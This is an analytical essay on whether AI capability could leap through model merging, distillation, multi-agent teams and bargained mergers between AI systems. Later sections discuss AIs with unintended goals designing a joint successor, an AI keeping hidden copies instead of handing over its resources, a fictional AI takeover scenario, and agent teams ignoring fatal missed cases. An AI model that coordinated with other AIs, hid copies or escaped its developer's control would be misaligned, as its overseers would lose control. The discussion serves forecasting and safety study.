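| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a screen | 51.3 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Physical surroundings | 51.0 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Average | 58.1 | 68.4 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Merging alone produced a model slightly worse than its best parent. After distillation, it was 1.4 points better on average, but it beat the relevant specialist in only one of five subjects. When Chang and colleagues distilled the documents specialist in the same way instead of the merged model, it reached 69.7, so almost all of the gain over the best parent came from distillation.

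These scores can also be used to test the opening arithmetic on real models. Suppose a task needs both science and screen use, and each score is an independent chance of success. The science specialist, which scored only 15.9 on finding items on a screen, would complete 11.6 per cent of such tasks. The documents specialist would complete 54.4 per cent, the merged and distilled model 55.6 per cent, and a perfect union of the specialists 58.1 per cent. The merged model therefore gains 44 percentage points over the science specialist, but only 1.2 over the documents specialist, the best parent, which was already fairly good at both skills.

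A student model can sometimes far outperform the teacher models it learns from. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student beat the matching specialist teacher on all four tasks and averaged 58.8, against about 44.7 for the specialists. Ordinary multi-teacher distillation levelled off near the specialists' average. But the successful student also learned from automatic checks of its own answers, and the teachers mainly determined which of those training signals to strengthen, so the result is better evidence for a new training method than for a gain from combining models.

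### Merging in released models

By 2024, developers had used merging in released models, including Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, according to Yadav and colleagues. By 2026, several companies were building specialist models and then consolidating them as a standard stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training one model to learn from separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of these teachers at more than ten. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with twelve, each with 250 billion parameters.

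The Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also use on-policy distillation, according to Xie and colleagues, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 learned from its specialists' written answers. The choice of method may matter less than developers think, because in Xie and colleagues' experiments both recovered about the same share of the specialists' ability, though the on-policy version used 15 to 23 times as much computing time for training.

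The results at this scale resemble those of the smaller experiments. *MOPD* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, matched or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. Merging at this scale did not produce a visible leap past the rest of the field. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were both months behind the leaders at release.

In all of these models, the specialists and the final model belong to one developer, and in most they share an ancestor. These are mergers within a lineage, and their gains are already part of the steady progress in the index. A sudden gain would therefore have to come from a much better method or from merging lineages that nobody has merged before.

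### Do the gains level off smoothly?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit changes as a developer adds specialists. They evaluated 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using up to nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, physics and coding. Their measure was the loss, which is high when a model finds the next piece of a text surprising. On average it followed the formula

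loss = *L* + *A*/(*k* + *b*)

where *k* is the number of specialists, *L* is the level that the loss approaches as *k* grows, *A* determines how much there is to gain, and *b* is a small correction. If *b* is zero, going from one specialist to two removes half of *A*, going from two to three removes a sixth, and going from five to six removes a thirtieth. In the experiments, six of the nine specialists were enough for 90 per cent of the total improvement.

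The reason is similar to why an average of many measurements is more reliable than one. Each specialist's change is partly useful in all the subjects and partly peculiar to its own training. Averaging *k* changes keeps the common part and reduces the variance of the peculiar parts to 1/*k* of what it was. Close to the ancestor, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the parameters. For a single parameter whose changes have mean μ and variance σ², the expected loss is

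*L*₀ + *g*μ + ½*h*μ² + ½*h*σ²/*k*

where *L*₀ is the ancestor's loss, and *g* and *h* are the slope and curvature of the loss at that point. Only the last term depends on the number of specialists, and it shrinks steadily as *k* rises.

Larger models ended with a lower loss. With nine specialists merged, the average loss was 0.74 for the smallest models and 0.43 for those with 32 billion parameters. Merging more specialists therefore doesn't eliminate the gain from using a bigger model.

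However, the smooth curve comes partly from the method. Wang and colleagues averaged over many combinations of specialists, which would hide a pair that worked unusually well together. Loss also tends to change more smoothly than success at whole tasks. Their task scores were much noisier than the loss and mostly stopped improving after about three specialists.

Hitit and colleagues' average scores also rose gradually, on a test that used whole questions. Merging two models barely changed the score compared with the ancestor, merging four added half a point, and merging twelve added one point.

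Individual skills can still appear late. Liang and colleagues moved the parameters gradually from the ancestor's values towards each specialist's. Business understanding improved early, but general reasoning and agent work improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were close to the specialist's. A small improvement in a merging method could therefore restore a skill quite suddenly. But one of the parents would already have that skill, so the best score available for it would hardly change.

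The published experiments thus give little evidence that merging models from one lineage would cause a sudden leap in the best available ability. The main possible exception is tasks that need many skills at once. Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, so they would miss much of the gain on work like the Japanese contract.

### Could separately built AIs trade what they have learned?

Mergers between lineages depend on whether separately built AIs could trade what they had learned, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008. Such trading would help rivals keep up with one another.

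Yudkowsky thought such trading would be very hard. AI researchers at the time used so many designs that merely creating a common language for facts would have been an immense job. He argued that even two AIs with the same design might form their own concepts after seeing an apple, and their thoughts would then be "effectively written in a different language". He expected sharing to get harder at first as AIs became more sophisticated. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then settle on a few, so sharing would become easier as AI designs became more standard.

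Hanson was right about standardisation, since nearly all leading language models now use some form of the transformer, which has made it easy to copy methods between companies. Developers can also connect some separately trained models, for example by training a small connector that passes an image model's output to a language model. The combined system can answer questions about pictures, which the language model could not do alone.

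Yudkowsky was right that two systems need more than a common design to exchange parameters directly. The tiny networks above can both calculate *x* − *y*, but averaging them destroys that ability because their units are in different orders. Rearranging the units can help, but the large mergers described here all avoid the problem by starting from a common ancestor. Nobody has shown that averaging the parameters of a GPT model and a Claude model would be useful, and if their layers differ in size or number, the parameters would not correspond.

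A model can learn from other models' answers much more easily than it can be merged with them. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a way to teach a student model from the visible solutions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, without access to their parameters, word probabilities or hidden reasoning. The student still has to learn the material through training, but that training doesn't require information about how the teacher models store it.

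Learning from an unrelated teacher can fail or weaken the student's other skills. *MOPD* reports an experiment in which training became steadily less stable when the teacher and student had different origins, and one run collapsed after about 18 steps. Training on written answers can be more robust, but the student may forget other things. Xie and colleagues used teachers' written answers to teach agent work to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its scores in other subjects fell by 5 points when the teachers were the same size and by 15 points when they had 8 billion parameters.

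Hanson's forecast has held up better overall, because knowledge does pass between rival systems, though mostly through teaching. This reliance on teaching makes a sudden gain from merging two leading lineages less likely. The developers would need a new round of training, and the systems may have less to teach each other than their separate origins suggest, since the best models already make many of the same mistakes. A follower has much more to gain by learning from the leader, but it mostly gains abilities the leader already has.

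## Could many weaker agents together form a highly capable system?

Separately built models are hard to combine into one, but they can work together without exchanging parameters. One agent can pass a job to another in plain language, as a lawyer passes a tax question to an accountant. Tomašev and colleagues argue in their patchwork AGI hypothesis that general ability may first appear in a network of cooperating agents with complementary skills, before any single agent has it.

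In their financial report example, the orchestrator delegates to one agent that can search for news and filings, one that specialises in reading documents and one that can run code. The group can analyse a company's finances, although none of its members can do so alone.

These agents differ mostly in their tools. One capable model with all of these tools could probably produce the whole report. The example illustrates delegation well, but it is weak evidence that a group can do more than the best single agent.

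### What would hold a patchwork together?

Agents differ partly because of their training and scaffolding, the latter being the software around a model that supplies instructions, tools and an order of work. Scaffolding designed for one field tends to make an agent better in that field and less useful elsewhere. To work together, agents need a way to find and understand one another. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let them connect to tools and other agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as the agents' own skills.

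Tomašev and colleagues expect specialist models to remain in use because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a strong model costs $10 per task, a small one costs 50 cents, and the small one can handle nine tasks in ten. A company that sends each task to the cheapest model able to do it pays an average of $1.45 per task. Tomašev and colleagues think much of the coming progress will consist of better routing of this kind.

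The network's growth would depend on how much it costs to connect agents and put them to work. Electricity and computers raised productivity only after businesses had spent years reorganising around them. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if common standards make connecting them almost free.

General ability might then build up gradually as agents with new skills join the system, or arrive suddenly when a much better orchestrator combines existing skills that nobody could use together before. A central orchestrator may not be necessary, since agents could find each other in a directory and buy the skills they lack.

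Such a system might go unnoticed because no single developer would have set out to build it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate, because a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information may be working as one system. The network might also include people, and it would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and gave the people only narrow jobs.

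### Services, societies and group agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion by starting from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. As AI takes over the tasks of AI research, it speeds up the creation of further AI. Drexler called the eventual result Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of services that covers nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. Improvements anywhere in the research system would help it produce further improvements, without any program needing to rewrite itself.

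In a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he said that the "C" in CAIS "does the work of 'G' in AGI". CAIS is general because it can produce whatever skill is missing, whereas a patchwork gets its generality by combining the skills of its existing agents. The language models that appeared soon afterwards changed what a specialised service could be, since one model can translate, summarise and write code. Many specialised services are now adapted versions of a general model.

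Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares his own case against a local takeoff with Drexler's argument. Drexler considers whether tasks are lumpy, meaning they need one big agent rather than many small services, while Hanson considers whether innovation is lumpy, meaning it comes in a few big advances. Small tasks do not guarantee small innovations, because a better way of coordinating a thousand services could improve all of them at once.

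Evans and colleagues argue more broadly that intelligence has always been social. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several voices, with one voice questioning another's steps. These debates emerged even though developers rewarded the models only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues attribute the models' greater accuracy on hard problems to the debates, and tested this by prompting and amplifying the debates. They also expect agents to split into copies, divide up a task and recombine the results. But if one model can hold the debate internally, a team of separate agents may have less to add.

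Genewein and colleagues start later, with agents that have already reached human level. Many such agents might form a group agent, such as a fully automated company, with aims and knowledge distinct from those of its members. An AI chief executive could in effect speak to every employee, so the company would need few layers of management. Patchwork AGI and CAIS both imply that broad ability will exist before any single agent has it. The route Genewein and colleagues describe does not require this. Evans and colleagues could also be right about the social nature of intelligence even if a single model came first.

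### A mathematical case for specialists

In *Position*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prove that specialists with a router, a program that sends each task to one of them, will beat a single general model. Part of their argument is that two subjects can need different values of the same parameter, a conflict that also limits model averaging.

The rest concerns how much data a model needs. Suppose a problem has *D* dimensions, roughly the number of features that can vary. The error of a generalist trained on *N* examples is then proportional to *N*^(−1/*D*). If the problem divides into *K* tasks, each with at most *d* dimensions, the combined error of the specialists is proportional to *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*).

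Suppose there are ten tasks with five dimensions each, 20 dimensions in all, and ten billion examples. Leaving out constant factors, the generalist's error is 0.32 and the specialists' combined error is 0.10. With only 100,000 examples, the generalist has the lower error, 0.56 compared with 1.0, because the formula adds up the errors of all ten specialists.

The proof assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the generalist cannot exploit the division into tasks. Real generalists can exploit it, for example through the "mixture of experts" design used in many large models, in which an internal router sends each piece of text to a few parts of the network. In Xie and colleagues' merging experiments, a single model trained on every subject did about as well as the merged specialists. The theory shows that specialists could have a large advantage under certain conditions, but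 experiments have to establish whether they do.

### Teams and single agents at equal compute

Five agents use at least five times as much computing as one agent that answers once, so a fair test gives the single agent the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) illustrates this in *PACE* with results from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time. Five agents that debated reached 71.5 per cent, but a majority vote among five answers, without any discussion, reached 74.7 per cent.

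Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine published studies. On average, teams scored about four percentage points lower than single agents that could make several attempts or had a matched budget. Teams beat a single quick attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared once the single agent could make several attempts and vote among its answers. This is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' main sign of a patchwork AGI, which is that a network solves tasks no member can solve alone, because a network may seem to do so when it has only had more tries.

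Results vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers together. "Centralised" teams had an orchestrator, "decentralised" teams debated, and "hybrid" teams used both an orchestrator and debate. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table gives average success rates in per cent, and the last column shows the change relative to the single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

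| Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent. Software and command-line work were tested on only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there may be noise, but the differences in finance and planning are too large to be explained that way.

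Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the regulatory news while another studies the filings and a third looks at operations, much as in Tomašev and colleagues' example. Planning in Minecraft is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. This left less of the budget for the only agent doing necessary work.

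Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to lower the score once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold is rough, because their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results not used to fit it, and teams whose agents debated each other still improved on office tasks where a single agent scored 63 per cent.

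A simple model of persuasion gives one reason to expect a limit on how accurate discussion can make a group. Suppose that in each round, 30 per cent of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one and 10 per cent of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, the next round raises the share to 60 per cent. If 90 per cent start out right, it falls to 84 per cent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the dividing line between gains and losses is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. The model assumes that agents switch at the same rates however many others agree with them, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

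Discussion can bring in new information only if the agents know different things. Suppose three agents each hold a secret digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. They need to pool all three digits, because any two reveal nothing about the answer. But agents may fail to combine what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence for a four-option question, the debating team scored worse than random guessing.

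Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams of agents and single agents equal numbers of "thinking" tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes while it reasons. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat the teams. A message between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its sender had read. An agent that made perfect use of everything it read would therefore gain nothing by delegating. Teams should become competitive when a single agent handles long material badly, or when the team can use more tokens.

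Some equal-budget comparisons favor teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate helped on a broad test of academic knowledge, though accuracy peaked at four agents. On the same test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting. The effect of debate on this test seems small in either direction.

Teams do better on long jobs that split into checkable pieces. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes software together with a proof that it works, and a team version that breaks each proof into smaller goals. For agents working step by step, starting a second, independent attempt became better than continuing the first after about 22 model calls, compared with about 1,200 for the team.

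Time is another reason to use a team. If agents can do a share *p* of a job in parallel, Amdahl's law from computer science limits the speed-up from *n* agents to

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*]

Five agents can finish a job at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20 per cent can. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that real teams generally followed this pattern, with differences between models. Extra agents eventually become wasteful. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used fewer tokens to develop websites as the team first grew, then more as it grew further.

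### When nobody takes responsibility

A team can also behave differently from its individual members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average to at least $1,445.

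A single agent usually gave more weight to catching sepsis cases, while a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, gave more weight to cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. Because a program that treats fewer patients is also cheaper, the gap does not simply mean that the team was less competent.

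Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, and fewer teams tested the whole program on patient data. Agents that did notice missed cases were more likely to ignore them or leave them to another agent. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher across the five models. The difference fell to four points after adjusting for whether an agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

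Greater capability did not consistently make the problem worse. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help on either task. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. A company can appoint such an agent, but a group of agents with different owners may have nobody with the authority to appoint one.

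Agents with different owners can work badly together even when each owner's requests are reasonable. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one environment, the users were researchers who shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

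Messaging did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents competed for appointments, Opus 5 teams booked more urgent patients when they could not message one another, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Three extra instructions, including one to book the patient before ending the call, raised the messaging team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues also found remedies in other environments, but each environment needed a different one.

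### Could a better orchestrator cause a jump?

The clinic experiment shows that changing how agents coordinate can sharply raise a group's performance without changing the model. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general example, a system called ScaleMAS that has no orchestrator. Agents publish short notes on finished work in a shared library and cite the earlier notes they used. A search returns only a few notes, so the amount each agent reads does not grow with the group. A note moves up in later searches each time another agent cites it, and moves back down if the citations stop.

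Increasing the group from one agent to sixteen raised a small open-weight model's score on a web research test from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent. At a budget of about 20 million tokens a question, eight agents using the library scored 60.0 per cent, while sixteen agents that all had to read one shared record scored 26.0 per cent. A new way of coordinating the same model more than doubled the score, which is close to the sudden change Tomašev and colleagues describe.

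On the same test, four copies of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 72.0 per cent without communicating. Eight copies that debated scored 73.0 per cent, and eight that used the library scored 79.8 per cent, on a similar budget. The library therefore improved on the best alternative by about seven points, rather than doubling its score.

Qi and colleagues found a larger effect on a test they built to reward sharing information. Agents searched software manuals for 20 planted contradictions. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent found 10.6 per cent of them, and a group of eight found 57.5 per cent. The scoring did not penalise false alarms, which favours larger groups.

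Adding agents to an existing design appears to bring steadier gains. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system in which several subagents carry out AI research, and its scores closely followed the formula

score = 100 × *g*/(*g* + 1)

where *g* grows with the logarithm of the number of subagents and the logarithm of the time they have. In a simple case where one subagent scores 50, three would score 67 and seven would score 75. There was no critical number at which the group suddenly became much more capable.

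A jump in capability is therefore more likely to come from a new way of coordinating agents than from adding more of them, and it would be largest where existing coordination is poor. An orchestrator is easy to introduce because it can direct existing models without retraining them. Its inventor could apply it to a whole network within days. Competitors could adopt a published design almost as fast, so the network's capability might jump without giving any one developer a lasting lead.

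### Would a stronger single model make the team unnecessary?

Patchwork AGI may never matter if single models keep learning to do what teams can do. Developers already train specialists and then distil them into one model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one agent could match a team of copies of itself by playing each role in turn within a single conversation. The single agent also needed less computation, because it could reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. If Kim and colleagues are right about the ceiling, teams will lose their advantage on more tasks as models improve. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5 from 2025, and current models are far better.

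*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares giving one agent more time to think with running more agents on the same fixed computing budget. The better choice depends partly on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computing. If doubling its budget helps only a little, a team has more room to do better.

Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists will remain cheaper for most work. That is probably true, but it supports only part of their hypothesis. The company in the earlier example saved money by sending nine tasks in ten to a small model, but it still sent the hardest tasks to the strong one, and the network could do nothing that the strong model could not. Teams can stay in use because they are cheaper, long after the best single model has become at least as capable.

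Access may be a better reason to expect teams to last. A hospital's agent can read patient records and a bank's agent can move money, but training an outside model doesn't give it permission to do either. A single model can also handle only so much material at once and work only so fast. According to Paliskara and colleagues, OpenAI used many agents to obtain its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Teams may therefore continue to achieve things first, but as teams of the strongest available agents rather than weak ones.

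### Are copies of one model one system or many?

Most of the teams in these experiments were copies of one model, so their gains came within a single lineage. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in current teams is often superficial, because the agents differ mainly in their instructions. They think most of the efficiency gains come from working in parallel, and they leave open whether a group made from one model can gain much more than that.

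Copies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* agents are worth about

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

unrelated ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate this effective team size from a small trial, and distinguishes teams that reach a fixed ceiling from those that still gain from new members.

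Copies can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups of Google's Gemini agents completed 5.0 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its instructions, but only to 5.5 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers gave identical agents a reason to choose differently, although the overall share of requests for each option hardly changed.

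A team of copies still counts as one system when counting how many systems reach high capability, because a rival that matches the underlying model can build a similar team. But predicting what the team will do requires treating its members as separate agents. Srinivasan and colleagues found that nine copies made different choices from one copy, and Paliskara and colleagues found that agents working for different users competed even when they ran on the same model.

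A network of agents from several developers would bring together AI lineages that had developed separately. A single agent can imitate a team of copies more easily than it can imitate a mixed team like this. But the leading models make many of the same mistakes, so a network of agents from five companies would probably contain fewer than five independent sources of judgement.

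## Would separate AI systems or projects choose to merge?

The mergers described so far involve one developer averaging its own models or having its agents work as a team. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents with different owners often work badly together. One remedy would be to merge. Two AI systems with different goals might agree to build a joint successor, or the companies that own them might combine. Each party would agree only if it expected to do better than it would alone.

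### Building a joint successor

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, as the computer engineer Wei Dai observed in *trade or merge?* (2008). Trading requires negotiating terms and enforcing contracts. Merging avoids some of this, but the new company must monitor managers and staff whose interests differ from its own. Two AIs could avoid that monitoring by building a third AI that pursues an agreed mixture of their goals and giving it everything they control. They would have to check its goals only once, during construction. Dai suggested that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one for this reason. He argued again in 2019 that AIs could coordinate far more easily than people, who cannot design such a successor.

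A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher the more an AI wants that outcome. If the two AIs have utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, their successor does whatever gives the highest expected value of

*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂

where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the first AI's goals count.

Suppose AI 1 and AI 2 together control 100 data centres, and each wants as many as possible working on its own goal. Extra data centres matter less to an AI that already has many, so let each AI's utility be the square root of the number working on its goal. A fight would destroy 36 data centres, leaving the winner with 64 and a utility of 8, and the loser with nothing. AI 1 has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so the expected utility of fighting is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for AI 1 and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for AI 2. If they instead merged into a successor that maximised *w*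 times AI 1's utility plus (1 − *w*) times AI 2's, it would divide the data centres between their goals in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)².

| Choice | Data centres for each goal | Value to AI 1 | Value to AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 64 for the winner | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Successor, *w* = 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Successor, *w* = 0.54 | 58 and 42 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Successor, *w* = 0.75 | 90 and 10 | 9.5 | 3.16 |

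Both AIs prefer a successor to a fight at any *w* from about 0.36 to 0.74. At 0.75, AI 2 would just rather fight.

Where they settle in that range depends on their bargaining power, and so on what each side could get without a deal. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting, which here gives a *w* of about 0.54. If AI 1's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, *w* would rise to about 0.62 and AI 1's goal would get 73 data centres.

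The weight means little by itself because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If AI 2 doubled all its utilities, its preferences would stay the same, but a successor with *w* = 0.5 would give it 80 data centres instead of 50. So the AIs would have to bargain over outcomes and then work out which weight produces the ones they agree on.

Some goals are hard to combine in this way. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share. If their successor gave the two goals equal weight, it would pursue whichever was slightly more likely to succeed and abandon the other, so the AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. The two could still agree to merge by lottery. If a destructive war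 would give each AI a 30 per cent chance of success, both should prefer to toss a fair coin and build a successor that pursues the winner's goal.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Dai's second example concerns beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would be worth 2 units if spent on something else. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Without merging, each would try its own and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

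Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient agreement looks like in such cases. An agreement is efficient if no alternative would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each judges by its own beliefs. Critch proved that the joint machine must choose the action that maximises

*w* × *P*₁ × *E*₁[*U*₁] + (1 − *w*) × *P*₂ × *E*₂[*U*₂]

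Here *E*₁[*U*₁] is how well the action would serve party 1, according to party 1's own beliefs. *P*₁ is the probability those beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. *E*₂[*U*₂] and *P*₂ are the same quantities for party 2. A party therefore gains influence if its beliefs predicted the observations well and loses influence if they predicted them badly.

In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20. But both would rather tell the robot to give Alice everything if the cake looks red and Bob everything if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot can carry out this bet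 only if its weights can change. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the formula changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.05, or nine to one in Alice's favour.

Alice and Bob cannot both be right, so one of them will get no cake. Each such observation multiplies the ratio of their weights. If they started with equal weights, and Alice's beliefs gave each of three independent observations nine times the probability that Bob's did, she would end up with 729 times his weight. A merger that began as an even compromise could thus end with a successor that serves almost entirely one side's goals.

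The shift occurs only if the parties still disagree after discussion. Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account. If Alice knew that Bob had seen something she hadn't, she might change her mind, or offer him more weight in exchange for the information. Parties with identical beliefs would keep fixed weights. Since the leading AI systems learn from much the same data, they may disagree less than Alice and Bob do, but even small differences in prediction add up over many observations.

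### Why a deal might fail

Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI while it was being built than to prove what code an existing one was running. That may hold for programs designed to be inspected. A present-day language model has billions of parameters and no separate part that anyone can read as its utility function, so its makers can't reliably establish what goals it has, let alone verify that a new model has a weighted mixture of two models' goals. More capable AIs might learn to verify goals in such models, or might redesign themselves so that others could inspect their goals. An AI that could prove its intentions would have an advantage in making deals, which is some reason to expect such designs eventually.

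The parties also have reasons to lie. Critch points out that Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal to get a higher weight. Honest overconfidence causes the same problem. In the data centre example, suppose each AI is 90 per cent sure that it would win a fight. Fighting then seems worth 7.2 to each. Each needs at least 52 of the 100 data centres to match that, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

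An AI that agrees to merge might still not hand over all its resources. It can copy itself, so it might give up its known data centres and keep a copy running somewhere else. Its owner may also object. If a developer has built an AI to accept correction and shutdown, that AI can't honestly promise its resources to a successor that the developer does not control.

Copies of a single AI that share one goal would have no need to bargain over goals. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that companies stop growing largely because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company staffed by AIs that all served its chief executive would avoid most of that cost, and some countries might put their entire economies under one AI for the same reason. But Dai overstates the benefit of shared goals. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, nine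 copies of one model given the same task neglected problems that a single copy would have dealt with.

### A joint successor in fiction

AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes how such a merger might happen. An American AI, Agent-5, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, have both acquired goals their developers never intended. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both countries. Consensus-1 instead pursues a compromise between the goals of the two AIs, and has no remaining rival.

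In the scenario, the two sides address the handover problem by replacing their systems in stages while each monitors the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the work is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the new AI on 30 per cent of its own machines as well as everything its opponent has. Once most of a country's machines run the new AI, that AI will also search for old copies in hidden data centres. This assumes that both sides can verify the new AI's goals, a problem the scenario treats as solved by then.

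AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a related story that begins with three American companies a month apart. It ends with three AIs splitting the rights to outer space 50, 25 and 25 per cent and designing another Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. They need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only the new AI, and even then they aren't certain that it has the goals they intended.

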